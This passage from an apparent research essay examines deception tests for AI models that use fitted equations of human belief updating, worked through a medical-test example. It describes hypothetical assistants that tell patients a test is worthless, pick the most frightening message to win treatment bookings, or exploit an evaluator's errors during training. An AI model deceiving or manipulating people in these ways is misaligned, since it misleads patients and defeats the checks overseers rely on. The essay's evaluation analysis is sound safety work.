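These scores show how well the model separates true claims from false ones, but a deception test depends on which claims people believe. A model that classified every claim correctly would score perfectly, yet it would be useless as a model of readers who are easily misled. The same problem affects the paper's most interesting result. On claims attributed to someone, such as "Senator X claims that...", the simulated reader with k = 1 made larger errors than the one with k = 0, while the reader with k = 2 made the smallest. Madhyastha suggests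 that teaching people to notice who is speaking, without teaching them to question the speaker's motives, could make them easier to deceive. That is worth testing on people, but so far the evidence comes only from simulated readers.

Another approach is to learn f from data without choosing a formula. The best-known example is Centaur (2025), a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. On almost all the tasks, it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did. Critics object that a model can predict choices well without reasoning as people do, and may then fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A deception test could use an f that doesn't reason as people do, provided its predictions are right. Failure on unfamiliar tasks is the more serious worry,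 because an assistant under training will produce messages unlike anything in those experiments. A test would also need to predict beliefs, but most of Centaur's data are choices.

### When the test prefers a lie

Even a listener equation that predicted people perfectly would cause trouble. Suppose clinic rules forbid the assistant to give patients a personal risk figure. It can't send n, and can report only the result and how accurate the test is. In effect it chooses a likelihood ratio L to tell the patient, who believes it. The patient's odds are then L^c × (1/99)^d. Setting these equal to the assistant's own odds of 10/99 and solving for L gives

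L = [10 × (1/99)^(1 − d)]^(1/c)

For an ideal listener this is 10, which is the true value. For a patient with c = 1 and d = 0.5 it is 10/√99, or 1.005. The patient therefore ends up closest to the assistant's credence when told that the test is almost worthless.

The test passes this lie and, worse, fails the accurate report because the lie was available. The report leaves the patient's estimate at 50%, while the lie leaves it at 9.1%, so the test counts the report as deceptive and the lie as honest. Comparing only true messages would prevent this but has drawbacks of its own.

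Which lie the assistant should tell depends on the estimates of c and d. With the unpaid single-signal figures, it should claim a likelihood ratio of about 2. With the paid single-signal figures, it should claim about 0.7, telling patients that a positive result makes the disease *less* likely. With the sequential figures, it should exaggerate and claim about 27.

The weighted rule predicts that a patient who hears that a test is worthless will move from 1% to 9%, just as it does for an empty message, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Kahneman and Tversky gave people no description, they answered with the base rate, but an uninformative description led both groups to a median answer of 50%. Some later experiments reproduced this and others did not. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) asked people to update after a draw that contained no beads, and their average confidence fell from 69.9%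 to 66.9%, which corresponds to a d of about 0.84. With that value, the patient would move to only about 2%.

The doubt about empty messages affects how well the lie works, but the lie would still do better on the test than the accurate report. Even a patient who stayed at 1% would be about 8 percentage points from q, whereas the accurate report leaves the patient with d = 0.5 about 41 points away.

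#### Is the correction helpful or disrespectful?

The lie spares the patient needless fear and perhaps needless treatment, and leaves them with the estimate they would have reached by reasoning correctly. Someone who cares only about that estimate has no reason to object to the lie.

But the patient now has a false belief about the test. Suppose they take a second, independent test of the same kind and it comes back negative. The correct probability of disease falls to 1.1%. If the patient knows how accurate the test is and again applies d = 0.5, they end up at 9.9%. If they think the test is worthless, they ignore the negative result, neglect the base rate again and end up at 24%. The lie therefore makes their second estimate worse, although it improved the first.

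The deception test misses this because it evaluates one claim at a time. A developer could add the claim "the test is informative" to the list, and the lie would score badly on that claim. But someone would have to choose the claims and their weights, and the lie would still score best under some weightings.

The lie also takes away the patient's choice about whether to have their errors corrected this way. People might reasonably agree to it, much as some people set their watches five minutes fast. But this patient hasn't agreed, and asking would make the correction less effective, since a patient who knows that the assistant understates accuracy can adjust for it. The deception test gives the same result whether or not the patient consented.

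There are usually better ways to help. Benjamin describes three ways to reduce reasoning errors: present the problem differently, teach people to reason correctly, or do the calculation for them. Presenting the problem as counts helps only partly, as the physicians' results showed, and base-rate neglect can persist after extensive practice with feedback. Message n does the calculation for the patient and contains nothing false. If clinic rules force the assistant to either alarm patients or lie to them, the sensible remedy is to change the rules.

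### One message for different listeners

A single pair of exponents may describe hardly anyone. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested people on a much wider range of problems than earlier studies had and modelled each person separately. They found two groups, one that almost entirely ignored base rates and one that almost entirely took them into account. Averaging across the two groups would suggest moderate neglect, which few people showed.

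The difficulty arises even with a milder split. Suppose half the patients have d = 1 and half have d = 0.5, all with c = 1, and the assistant must tell everyone the same thing about the test's accuracy.

| Likelihood ratio the assistant reports | Patients with d = 1 | Patients with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 9.2% | 50% |
| 3.2 (best for the average d of 0.75) | 3.1% | 24% |
| 1 (a worthless test) | 1% | 9.1% |

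No single figure works for both groups, because the second group's odds are always about ten times the first group's. The compromise figure in the middle row is false and misleads everyone.

A developer might try to minimise the average error across patients. If the two groups are equal in size, the assistant should then tell everyone that the test is worthless, which gives an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 20 if it tells the truth. All the harm falls on the patients who reason correctly, because the assistant lies to them to correct a mistake that only the other patients make. Telling the truth gives the lower average error only if at least five-sixths of patients have d = 1. Whatever the proportions, no figure between the true one and "worthless" gives a lower average error than both.

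Real audiences are probably more varied than this. In several of the experiments Benjamin reviews, a third to half of participants did not update at all when they received a new signal. Patients who responded this way would stay at 1% whatever the assistant told them about the test's accuracy.

An AI system could avoid the compromise by estimating each person's d from the conversation and choosing its words accordingly. Few people would object if it varied only its explanations, using counts for one patient and a worked calculation for another. But if it varied its claims about accuracy, it would tell patients different things about the same test, and those with the lowest d would receive the false claims. In a second study by Ashinoff and colleagues, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about unusual beliefs tended to have a lower d. The correlation was weak, at −0.25, but it suggests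 that such a system would lie more often to people who already had more trouble judging what is true.

These individual estimates are also noisy. In the same research, people with a lower d gave more variable answers when they saw identical evidence twice. The predictions are therefore probably least reliable for the people who most need the test's protection.

If the assistant can send n and patients adopt that figure, much of the problem disappears, because a speaker who can state the conclusion doesn't need to predict how each listener would have calculated it.

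### Training against a fitted listener

The fitted listener's errors matter more if a developer uses it to train the assistant as well as to judge its messages, because training changes which messages the assistant sends.

Suppose a developer fits a listener with d = 0.5, but the patients who use the assistant all have d = 1. Before training, the assistant reports the test's accuracy truthfully, and patients correctly conclude their chance of disease is 9.2%. Training against the fitted listener is meant to remove deception, but it teaches the assistant to deceive patients by saying the test is worthless. The fitted listener's predicted belief is now almost exactly q, so the score is nearly perfect, but the actual patients believe their risk is 1%.

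The damage can be just as serious when the fitted listener is right on average. For example, the model might predict that each of 1,000 possible messages will leave the patient at 9.2%, while the beliefs they actually produce vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An auditor who sampled messages at random would find the model unbiased and fairly accurate. But if the clinic rewards the assistant when patients agree to treatment, training will favour the message that frightens patients most, because all 1,000 pass the deception test equally well. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that message will leave patients at roughly 25% on average, about 16 points too high.

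The assistant can again find such messages by trial and error, and a larger set of messages gives it more errors to choose from. A flexible learned model may make smaller errors than the weighted rule on ordinary messages, but it may also fail strangely on unusual ones, and the assistant would tend to find those failures during training. The same risk applies to the language model that stood in for the house buyer in Abdulhai and colleagues' work.

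A developer can respond by showing the trained assistant's messages to real people, measuring what they believe and refitting the model. This is better than testing the model only on the original data, because it checks for errors on the kinds of messages the assistant has learned to produce. But new errors can emerge in the next round of training, and each round needs new participants. A developer could also keep the fitted listener out of training and use it only to audit finished systems. This reduces the pressure to exploit the model's errors but doesn't remove it, because rejecting systems until one passes also selects for systems that exploit those errors.

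#### An accurate model as a tool for manipulation

Better data would reduce these errors, but would also make the model more useful to anyone who wants to mislead people. Economic models of persuasion show how much a sender can gain from knowing how people update their beliefs. Kobayashi assumes the sender knows the receiver's updating rule, which the fitted model would provide.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can get convictions in at most 60% of cases before an ideal judge. If the judge has c = 1 and d = 0.5, a prosecutor who knows this can get convictions in 76% of cases by designing a less accurate investigation that still persuades the judge. If empty reports trigger base-rate neglect, sending one first raises the figure to 87%. Kobayashi proves that this kind of timing helps for any value of c, but stops helping once d reaches 1.

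The prosecutor needs the same number that a developer would need to protect the judge. If a company fits a detailed listener equation to its own users to show that its assistant doesn't deceive them, it can also use the equation to predict which true statements would most mislead each user. Publishing the equation would let outsiders check the company's test, but it would also let other persuaders make the same predictions.

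## How disputes about human reasoning change the verdict

A developer who fits a listener equation has to decide which experiments to trust and what their results mean. Researchers disagree about both, and some disagreements could reverse the result of the deception test even for a message as simple as m ("right about nine times in ten").

### Over-reaction and under-reaction

In the urn experiments that Benjamin reviewed, people mostly under-reacted to evidence, whereas studies of investors and forecasters tend to find that they over-react. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer an explanation for both. People usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they treat it as closer to ordinary strength than it is. They therefore over-react to weak evidence and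 under-react to strong evidence. Earlier experiments had mostly missed the over-reaction because they used strong evidence, with a single draw pointing to the right urn at least 60% of the time.

To test the idea, the researchers showed 500 people cards from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that each card came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, they varied the evidence from a card that was almost worthless to one that pointed to the right deck 95% of the time. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The average answers fit the formula

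perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Over-reaction gives way to under-reaction when a card is right about 64% of the time.

The patient's test has a likelihood ratio of 10, or a strength of 2.30, which the formula reduces to 1.66, or a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. A patient who reasons this way and uses the 1% prior correctly ends at 5%, so m leaves them too calm. Benjamin's unpaid single-signal figures put the patient at 24%, which is too alarmed. The weight on the evidence, c, is nearly the same in both cases, about 0.72 from the formula for m and 0.70 from Benjamin, so the gap comes almost entirely from d, the weight on the prior. In a follow-up with another 500 people, Augenblick and colleagues used priors of 25%, 33% and 50% and estimated d at 0.98 overall, with significant base-rate neglect only when the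 evidence was strong. A prior of 1% is far outside that range, so the follow-up doesn't show whether patients would neglect it.

The same pattern appeared outside the card experiments. Basketball fans who estimated a team's chances overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock option markets also moved too much when the outcome was far in the future, but not when it was near.

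If c falls as evidence gets stronger, a speaker can gain by splitting up the evidence, even when the listener's d is 1. Suppose an assistant has ten equally strong, independent findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 10. If it summarizes them in one sentence, the formula predicts that the patient's estimate will be 5%. If it lists them and the patient applies the formula to each, the perceived likelihood ratio is about 18 and the estimate rises to 15%. The weighted Bayes rule with a constant c and d = 1 predicts no difference between the summary and the list. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same overall strength, which suggests that a list might alarm patients less than the formula predicts. A developer would have to test lists on people to find out.

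#### The number of possibilities

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) argues that people's reactions also depend on how many possibilities they have to consider. The researchers recruited 3,856 people for experiments with bags of red and blue balls, and varied the number of bags from 2 to 11. People generally under-reacted when there were two equally likely bags, but most over-reacted when there were three, and the over-reaction grew with the number of bags.

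Their explanation is that people focus on the possibility that best fits the evidence and give it too much weight. Noise in people's calculations then pulls their answers back towards equal probabilities. Suppose a disease has five equally common grades, and a symptom occurs in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of patients, from the mildest grade to the worst. An ideal listener who learns that a patient has the symptom gives the worst grade a 28% chance. A listener who focuses on the worst grade, and so counts the symptom twice, gives it 36% before any noise. With only two possibilities, the noise tends to outweigh the effect of attention.

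Ba and colleagues' model and Augenblick and colleagues' formula predict opposite errors for message m. In the formula, people treat the evidence as closer to ordinary strength than it is, which lowers the patient's estimate to 5%. In the model, noise pulls the final answer towards 50%, which raises the estimate. If the noise has a weight of 20% (an invented figure), the patient ends at 0.8 × 9.2% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 17%, even without distortion from attention. With the five-point tolerance used earlier, m passes if the formula describes the patient and fails if the noise model does. Ba and colleagues found that people over-reacted to surprising evidence and under-reacted to evidence they expected, and a positive test for a rare disease is surprising.

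The same economists report in *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* (2025) that extra complexity makes people under-react more when no possibility stands out. An assistant can make a diagnosis stand out by naming it first or describing it vividly, so its wording might affect both the direction and size of a patient's error. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* adds that the contrast between weak and strong evidence can fail to hold when people neglect several features of a problem at once.

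The question a patient has in mind may matter too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, found that people under-reacted to signals when inferring the underlying state but over-reacted to the same signals when forecasting future outcomes. They trace most of the gap to the different shortcuts people use for the two tasks. If this holds for patients, someone who hears m could worry too little about having the disease and too much about ending up in hospital. Whether m passes the deception test would then depend on which of the two claims the developer chose to measure.

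### Framing as an error or an inference

So far, the dispute has been about what people end up believing. With framing, researchers broadly agree that wording influences people but disagree about whether it should.

A patient considering an operation might hear that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. Each statement implies the other, so a listener who considers only their literal content should respond to both the same way. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) describes a 1982 experiment in which McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read the outcomes as survival rates and others as death rates. Ten per cent of surgical patients died around the time of treatment, compared with none who had radiation. People chose surgery more often when they read survival rates.

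Psychologists have usually treated such results as evidence of irrationality. Sher and McKenzie (2006) object that two descriptions are equivalent in the relevant sense only if a listener can infer nothing useful from the speaker's choice between them. In everyday conversation, listeners can often infer something useful from that choice. People are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to report a research team's record to a manager, people were more likely to give the number of successes if the team was strong. A doctor who says "90% survive" may likewise be suggesting that the operation is safer than the alternatives.

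Suppose doctors quote the survival rate 80% of the time when an operation is safer than usual and 40% of the time when it is riskier, and quote the death rate otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a patient who starts out undecided should become 67% confident that the operation is safer than usual after hearing the survival rate, and 25% confident after hearing the death rate. Suppose also that an assistant has learned in training to sound encouraging, so it always quotes the survival rate, even though it knows this operation is riskier than usual. The assistant fails the deception test because its message leaves the patient 67% confident that the operation is safer, when quoting the death rate would have left them 25% confident.

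Whether an ideal-listener test would also catch this message depends on why the patient reacts to the wording. If the reaction is a bias, an ideal listener wouldn't share it, and the message passes. If the patient is inferring something from how doctors usually talk, an ideal listener with the same speaker model would infer it too, and the message fails. In that second case, the patient's mistake is to assume that the assistant chooses its words the way a doctor does. The framing effect can also help patients. If the operation is safer than usual, "90% survive" brings them closer to the truth, and "10% die" is the wording that fails.

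Many laboratory participants are in a similar position to the assistant's patient. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so it carries no information, but participants may respond as they would to an ordinary speaker. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that this shouldn't count as irrational. In one of their experiments, a doctor could say either that a treatment cured 80% of patients or that 20% remained sick, and just over half of participants thought it was in a patient's interest to let the choice of words influence them. In another, 45% of participants rated ground beef described as "85% lean" differently from ground beef described as "15% fat", and on average they considered it slightly reasonable to do so. Hearing arguments on both sides barely changed anyone's ratings of the beef.

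A habit can be unsound even if many people are comfortable with it. The information account also explains some framing effects better than others. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established it for choices between a safe and a risky option. In those experiments, both options appear in the same frame, so it's unclear why the frame should favour one of them. Participants in the lung cancer experiment likewise read either survival rates for both treatments or death rates for both. The account works best where a speaker describes a single option, as in the example of the encouraging assistant.

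McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a patient may have no settled preference between two treatments. A patient who then chooses differently under different wordings may not be making a mistake, because neither choice conflicts with anything they value more. The deception test doesn't cover this case, since the wording can change the patient's choice without giving them a false belief.

### Biases that make good use of limited effort

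The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend some biases as resource-rational, meaning they make the best use of limited time and computing power. Gigerenzer argues that simple rules of thumb can even be more accurate than elaborate calculations when the future is uncertain and data are scarce.

Augenblick and colleagues' formula shows how a bias can be resource-rational. They derive it from a listener who applies Bayes' rule to a noisy estimate of how strong the evidence is. The noisier the estimate, the more this listener should adjust it towards ordinary strength. In their model, the exponent of 0.76 means that, on a log scale, the variance of the noise is about a third of the variance of the strengths themselves. A patient who can't estimate a test's strength more precisely than this may therefore be doing as well as possible when they end at 5%.

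This makes it harder to blame the patient, but it doesn't change the deception test's result for a human listener, which depends only on what the patient ends up believing. A strategic speaker can still mislead patients. Treating evidence as closer to ordinary strength than it is works well on average for the evidence people usually meet, but a speaker who selects the evidence can choose cases where it works badly, such as a long series of weak findings.

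Another supposed sign of bias is polarization, where people who see the same evidence move further apart. Alan Jern and colleagues showed in 2014 that people who follow Bayes' rule can do this if they have different background beliefs. Suppose two patients who each put their chance of being ill at 9.2% learn that their doctor has ordered a repeat test. One thinks doctors are twice as likely to repeat a test when the patient is ill, so her estimate rises to 17%. The other thinks they are twice as likely to repeat it when the patient is healthy, so his falls to 5%. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that rational people can even polarize predictably when evidence is ambiguous. For example, someone who finds a flaw in an argument knows it is flawed, but someone who looks for a flaw and finds none may not know whether they missed one. People who search some arguments harder than others can therefore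 shift their beliefs in a predictable direction.

If two patients' beliefs move further apart after they receive the same message, a developer can't conclude that either patient reasoned badly. A test that gives its ideal listener a single set of background beliefs would still treat at least one of the patients as mistaken.

### One belief with several explanations

Suppose a developer knows only that a patient believes their chance of having the disease is 50% after hearing m. The patient could have started with the correct 1% prior and shown base-rate neglect, with d = 0.5. They could also have started at about 9% and followed Bayes' rule exactly, because multiplying odds of 1 to 10 by 10 makes them even. Or they could have started at 1% and given the test result twice its proper weight, with c = 2.

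If the patient neglected the base rate, they reached 50% after m through an error in reasoning. An ideal listener with the same 1% prior would end at 9.2%, so m passes the ideal-listener test. If the patient started at 9%, m left a false assumption uncorrected. An ideal listener with that prior would also end at 50%, so m fails the test as long as the definition uses the patient's own prior. Telling the patient that only 1 in 100 people like them has the disease could correct a wrong prior, but it wouldn't help a patient who already knew the figure and gave it too little weight.

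The patient may also be right. If they have symptoms they haven't mentioned, a prior of 9% could be reasonable, and 50% would then be the correct answer. The deception test would still count m as deceptive because it compares the patient's belief with the assistant's credence, which doesn't account for the symptoms.

The same ambiguity arises beyond this example. Ba and colleagues note that when there are only two possibilities, the distorted updating in their model matches exact Bayesian updating by someone with a wrong model of how the evidence arises. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result about preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide a person into a set of preferences and a planner that turns those preferences into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner paired with one set of preferences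 produces the same behaviour as a planner that is paired with the opposite preferences and always chooses the worst action by them. Observing more behaviour can't separate the two pairs, because they predict the same actions. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because absurd pairs like these can be about as simple as any other.

Beliefs are easier to investigate because a developer can ask people what they initially believed and then change the evidence. The table shows how three patients who are all at 50% after m would answer further questions.

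| Explanation for the 50% | Estimate before the result | Belief after m if told the base rate is 10% | Belief after a second, independent positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect (c = 1, d = 0.5) | 1% | 77% | 91% |
| Exact Bayes, prior of about 9% | 9% | 50–53% | 91% |
| Test counted twice (c = 2, d = 1) | 1% | 92% | 99% |

(The range in the middle row depends on whether the patient keeps their own prior or adopts the new figure.)

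The obvious way to detect a wrong prior is to ask for the patient's estimate before the result. But a patient might say 1% and then not use that number, so it's worth varying the base rate too, as Augenblick and colleagues did in their follow-up. A second positive result can show whether the patient overweights the test, but it can't distinguish base-rate neglect from a wrong prior, because the patient's odds are even after the first result and even odds stay the same whatever the value of d. A developer could also remind the patient of the 1% figure and see whether their estimate falls, or ask how they arrived at it.

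These measurements still depend on the assumption that c and d stay the same from one question to the next, and the experiments on confidence in the prior suggest that they can change. If a developer let c, d and the prior take any value for each question, every set of answers would again fit all three explanations. Some assumption about how people reason has to come from outside the data, as it does in Armstrong and Mindermann's case.

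### What language models expect of people

A developer could use an AI system, rather than a fitted equation, to predict what people will conclude. Sobel's definition allows this because it takes the receiver's beliefs from the sender's own model. Abdulhai and colleagues did something similar when they asked a language model what the house buyer believed.

There is some evidence that language models expect people to be too rational. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this standard. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with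 the standard but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. The smallest model's predictions had a lower correlation with the standard, at 0.57. Without step-by-step reasoning, no model's predictions fit either people's choices or the standard well. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to human choices than its predictions for humans.

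Having people review the system's predictions might not correct this. Liu and colleagues also used an earlier experiment in which people saw 47 choices between sets of items, such as candies, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. People's rankings closely matched those of a model that assumes the chooser is rational. In the candy version, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. So human reviewers may also assume that others are rational, and could approve a prediction that patients will end at 9.2% after m. To find the error, the developer would have to ask patients what they believe.

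The models in that work date from 2024, and the newer studies mostly measure how models make their own decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also found choices broadly consistent with expected utility. But *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that models show human-like biases when choosing between lotteries, such as giving too much weight to rare outcomes described to them. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. They found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but that advanced, large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

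A model that would answer 9.2% after m might expect a patient to do the same, but these studies didn't test that. Models can avoid this mistake, since Centaur learned from experimental data to predict people's choices well. But a general-purpose assistant may not have had such training, and a developer can't assume that a model that reasons better will also understand people's errors better. In Liu and colleagues' results, the stronger models' predictions were generally closer to the rational standard.

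If the assistant's own picture of people sets the standard for deception, an assistant can be excused because it misunderstands them. An assistant that expects patients to follow Bayes' rule predicts that a patient will end at 9.2% after reading message m, so the message counts as honest even if the patient ends at 50%. An intent requirement would also clear this assistant, because it didn't mean to alarm anyone. Another assistant that understood base-rate neglect and sent the same words would fail. A developer who trained systems on this standard would penalize the assistant with the more accurate view of its patients.

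An assistant with this picture of people could also misread what patients tell it. If a patient says they now think the chance of disease is 50%, an assistant that assumes they followed Bayes' rule will infer that they started at about 9%. It may then remind them that only 1 in 100 people like them has the disease, even though a patient who neglects base rates already knows this.

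## What counts as bypassing rational agency

The deception test depends only on what a listener ends up believing, but people who object to manipulation often object to how the listener came to believe it. For example, the lie that the medical test is worthless left the patient with almost the right estimate, yet the assistant seems to have gone around the patient's judgement when it could have appealed to it. People often call this bypassing a person's rational agency, which means changing the person's mind in a way that doesn't engage their capacity to respond to reasons.

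An ideal listener makes it easy to define bypassing rational agency precisely. Bayes' rule determines how much each message should change the beliefs of someone with a given prior and speaker model. If the beliefs of a real person with the same prior and speaker model change by a different amount, the difference must come from something other than good reasoning, and we could call that a bypass.

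The definition fails for a human listener because the listener equation includes people's shortcuts. The same equation handles a worked calculation and an alarming photograph, so there is no separate rational channel for a message to bypass. Making the equation more psychologically accurate worsens the problem, because every bias a developer adds then counts as part of how the person normally forms beliefs.

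### The ideal belief plus a gap

One way to keep both listeners in view is to write

f_human(m) = f_ideal(m) + g(m)

where g(m) is the gap between what the person believes after message m and what an ideal listener would believe. For the patient with d = 0.5, the 50% after m ("right about nine times in ten") is 9.2% plus a gap of about 41 percentage points. After n ("about 9 have the disease"), the gap is roughly zero. The problem is then to say which part of the gap is illegitimate.

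The gap between the ideal and the actual listener counts as bypassing rational agency only to the extent that the assistant controls it. The assistant controls the difference between the gap it leaves and the smallest gap it could have left, which here is the full 41 points.

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. Some defenders of nudges argue that since every presentation steers people somehow, choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a speaker isn't excused for choosing the wording that leaves the largest gap between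 the ideal and the actual listener just because every wording leaves some gap.

A gap of zero doesn't rule out bypassing either. A patient's errors can cancel, as they do after m when c = 0.20 and d = 0.60, and a hypnotist who planted a belief of exactly 9.2% would leave no gap. The size of the gap also depends on what the ideal listener knows. When "90% survive" moved an undecided patient to 67% confidence that an operation was safer than usual, the gap was 17 points if the ideal listener considers only the literal words, and zero if they know how doctors usually talk.

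Splitting the gap by its psychological causes doesn't settle the matter. In logarithms, the weighted Bayes rule gives

log(human odds) − log(ideal odds) = (c − 1) × log(likelihood ratio) + (d − 1) × log(prior odds)

For the patient with c = 1, the evidence term is zero, so the entire gap comes from the neglected prior, which m never mentions. The assistant may have reported the evidence fairly and the patient forgot the base rate, or the assistant may have chosen m because the patient would forget it. Both explanations fit the same numbers, so we need something other than the size or cause of the gap to decide between them.

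### Literal bypassing and hidden influence

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, examines the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. By these he means the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, adjust to new information and act on the result. Taken literally, bypassing means these abilities play no part. His examples are a man who controls someone's choices by operating directly on their brain, and a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash a colleague into working harder.

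Ordinary manipulation is rarely like that. In another of Gorin's cases, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The voters have to infer that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him, so the plan relies on their ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that everyday tactics such as exaggeration and guilt trips don't completely bypass deliberation. Message m doesn't either, because the patient reads it, understands it and draws a conclusion.

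Perhaps manipulation only has to stop people from reasoning properly, but Gorin's examples cast doubt on even that. In one, a doctor has decided not to give a 90-year-old woman a scarce and expensive treatment. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she "refuses" it. He exploits an existing flaw in her reasoning. But a doctor could use the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that the patient would endorse when well but temporarily can't reach by reasoning. Gorin thinks this is also manipulation, though not wrong.

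Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the person isn't consciously aware of how the influence works and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits framing effects well, since they tend to work unnoticed. The usual objection is that nagging and peer pressure are manipulative but obvious. That objection matters less for defining deception, because nagging mostly changes what people do rather than what they believe.

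A more serious problem for beliefs is deciding what must be visible for an influence to count as open. The patient knows that the assistant is trying to inform them about a test, but not that they are about to neglect a base rate. If people must understand the psychological process, almost no influence is open, since people seldom know how they arrived at a belief. If they only need to know that someone is trying to inform them, m is open even when the assistant picked it to frighten them. Some philosophers say the speaker's intention must be visible. On this view, m is hidden influence if the assistant wants to sell treatment while appearing only to inform, but not if it picked m without an ulterior aim.

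*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to AI. It defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Covertness is one of the paper's four dimensions of manipulation, along with the system's incentives, its intent and the harm it does.

Covertness is hard to measure. A researcher could ask people whether they noticed the system's influence, but they might be mistaken about how it works, and the question might prompt them to say yes. Even designers don't fully understand what their systems do. As a proxy for covertness, Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly people understand the system, and point to existing research on whether explanatory tools help people predict a model's behaviour.

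This proxy measures how opaque the system is, which may have little to do with any particular message. A patient understands a neural network equally badly whether it sends m or n. Carroll and colleagues themselves observe that many AI systems may already count as covert because people don't understand how they work. To compare two messages, a developer would need a narrower question, such as whether the patient can tell why the assistant chose the message it sent.

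### Reasons, agency and ideals

Good arguments can be manipulative too. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends that time earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin thinks this person manipulated you all along, although every argument engaged your reason and led you to something true. Each message would pass the deception test, and none would leave a gap between the ideal and the actual listener.

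He later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The speaker uses whatever works, whether or not it is also a good reason. A developer could test software for part of this by changing the facts so that the right answer changes, and checking whether the message changes too. If the disease affected 50% of people like the patient, a positive result would raise the probability to 91%, and m would give roughly the right impression. An assistant that sends m whether q is 9.2% or 91% isn't choosing its words according to what the patient has reason to believe.

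A printed leaflet would fail this check too, since every reader gets the same sentence. Gorin's word "deliberately" excludes the leaflet, but it makes the definition depend on intent. Klenk avoids this in *Interpersonal Manipulation* by defining manipulation as negligence. Manipulators don't choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person, but they needn't intend anyone to reason badly. This definition fits an assistant that was rewarded in training for booked treatments and not for whether patients understood their results. But it also counts the assistant as manipulative for sending n if it does so only because n happened to get more bookings. Because the definition concerns how the speaker chose the message, it doesn't identify which part of a gap is illegitimate, or even require a gap.

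The philosopher Massimo Renzo rejects the idea of bypassing altogether. In his 2025 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a manipulator exploits people's capacity to act for reasons to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons well. The victim either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This account avoids the difficulty that all influence passes through the listener's ordinary reasoning, because it holds that manipulation depends on that reasoning.

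Renzo's account is about action, but it extends naturally to belief and explains what was wrong with the lie about the worthless test. The assistant deliberately leads the patient to roughly the right estimate for a bad reason. The deception test can't detect this because it compares only the estimate with q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts like this need to specify which reasons count. The patient who reached 50% by exact Bayesian reasoning from a wrong prior of 9% responded perfectly to their reasons as they saw them, but fell far short when judged by the facts.

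#### Whose ideals?

Robert Noggle's 1996 account is more specific about what goes wrong in the victim's mind. He defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the decision. The ideal for attention perhaps best explains what is wrong with m. Every word of m is true, but it draws the patient's attention to the test's accuracy and away from the disease's rarity. Anne Barnhill adds that the shortfall is typically against the person's own interest, which would cover a patient who pays for treatment they don't need.

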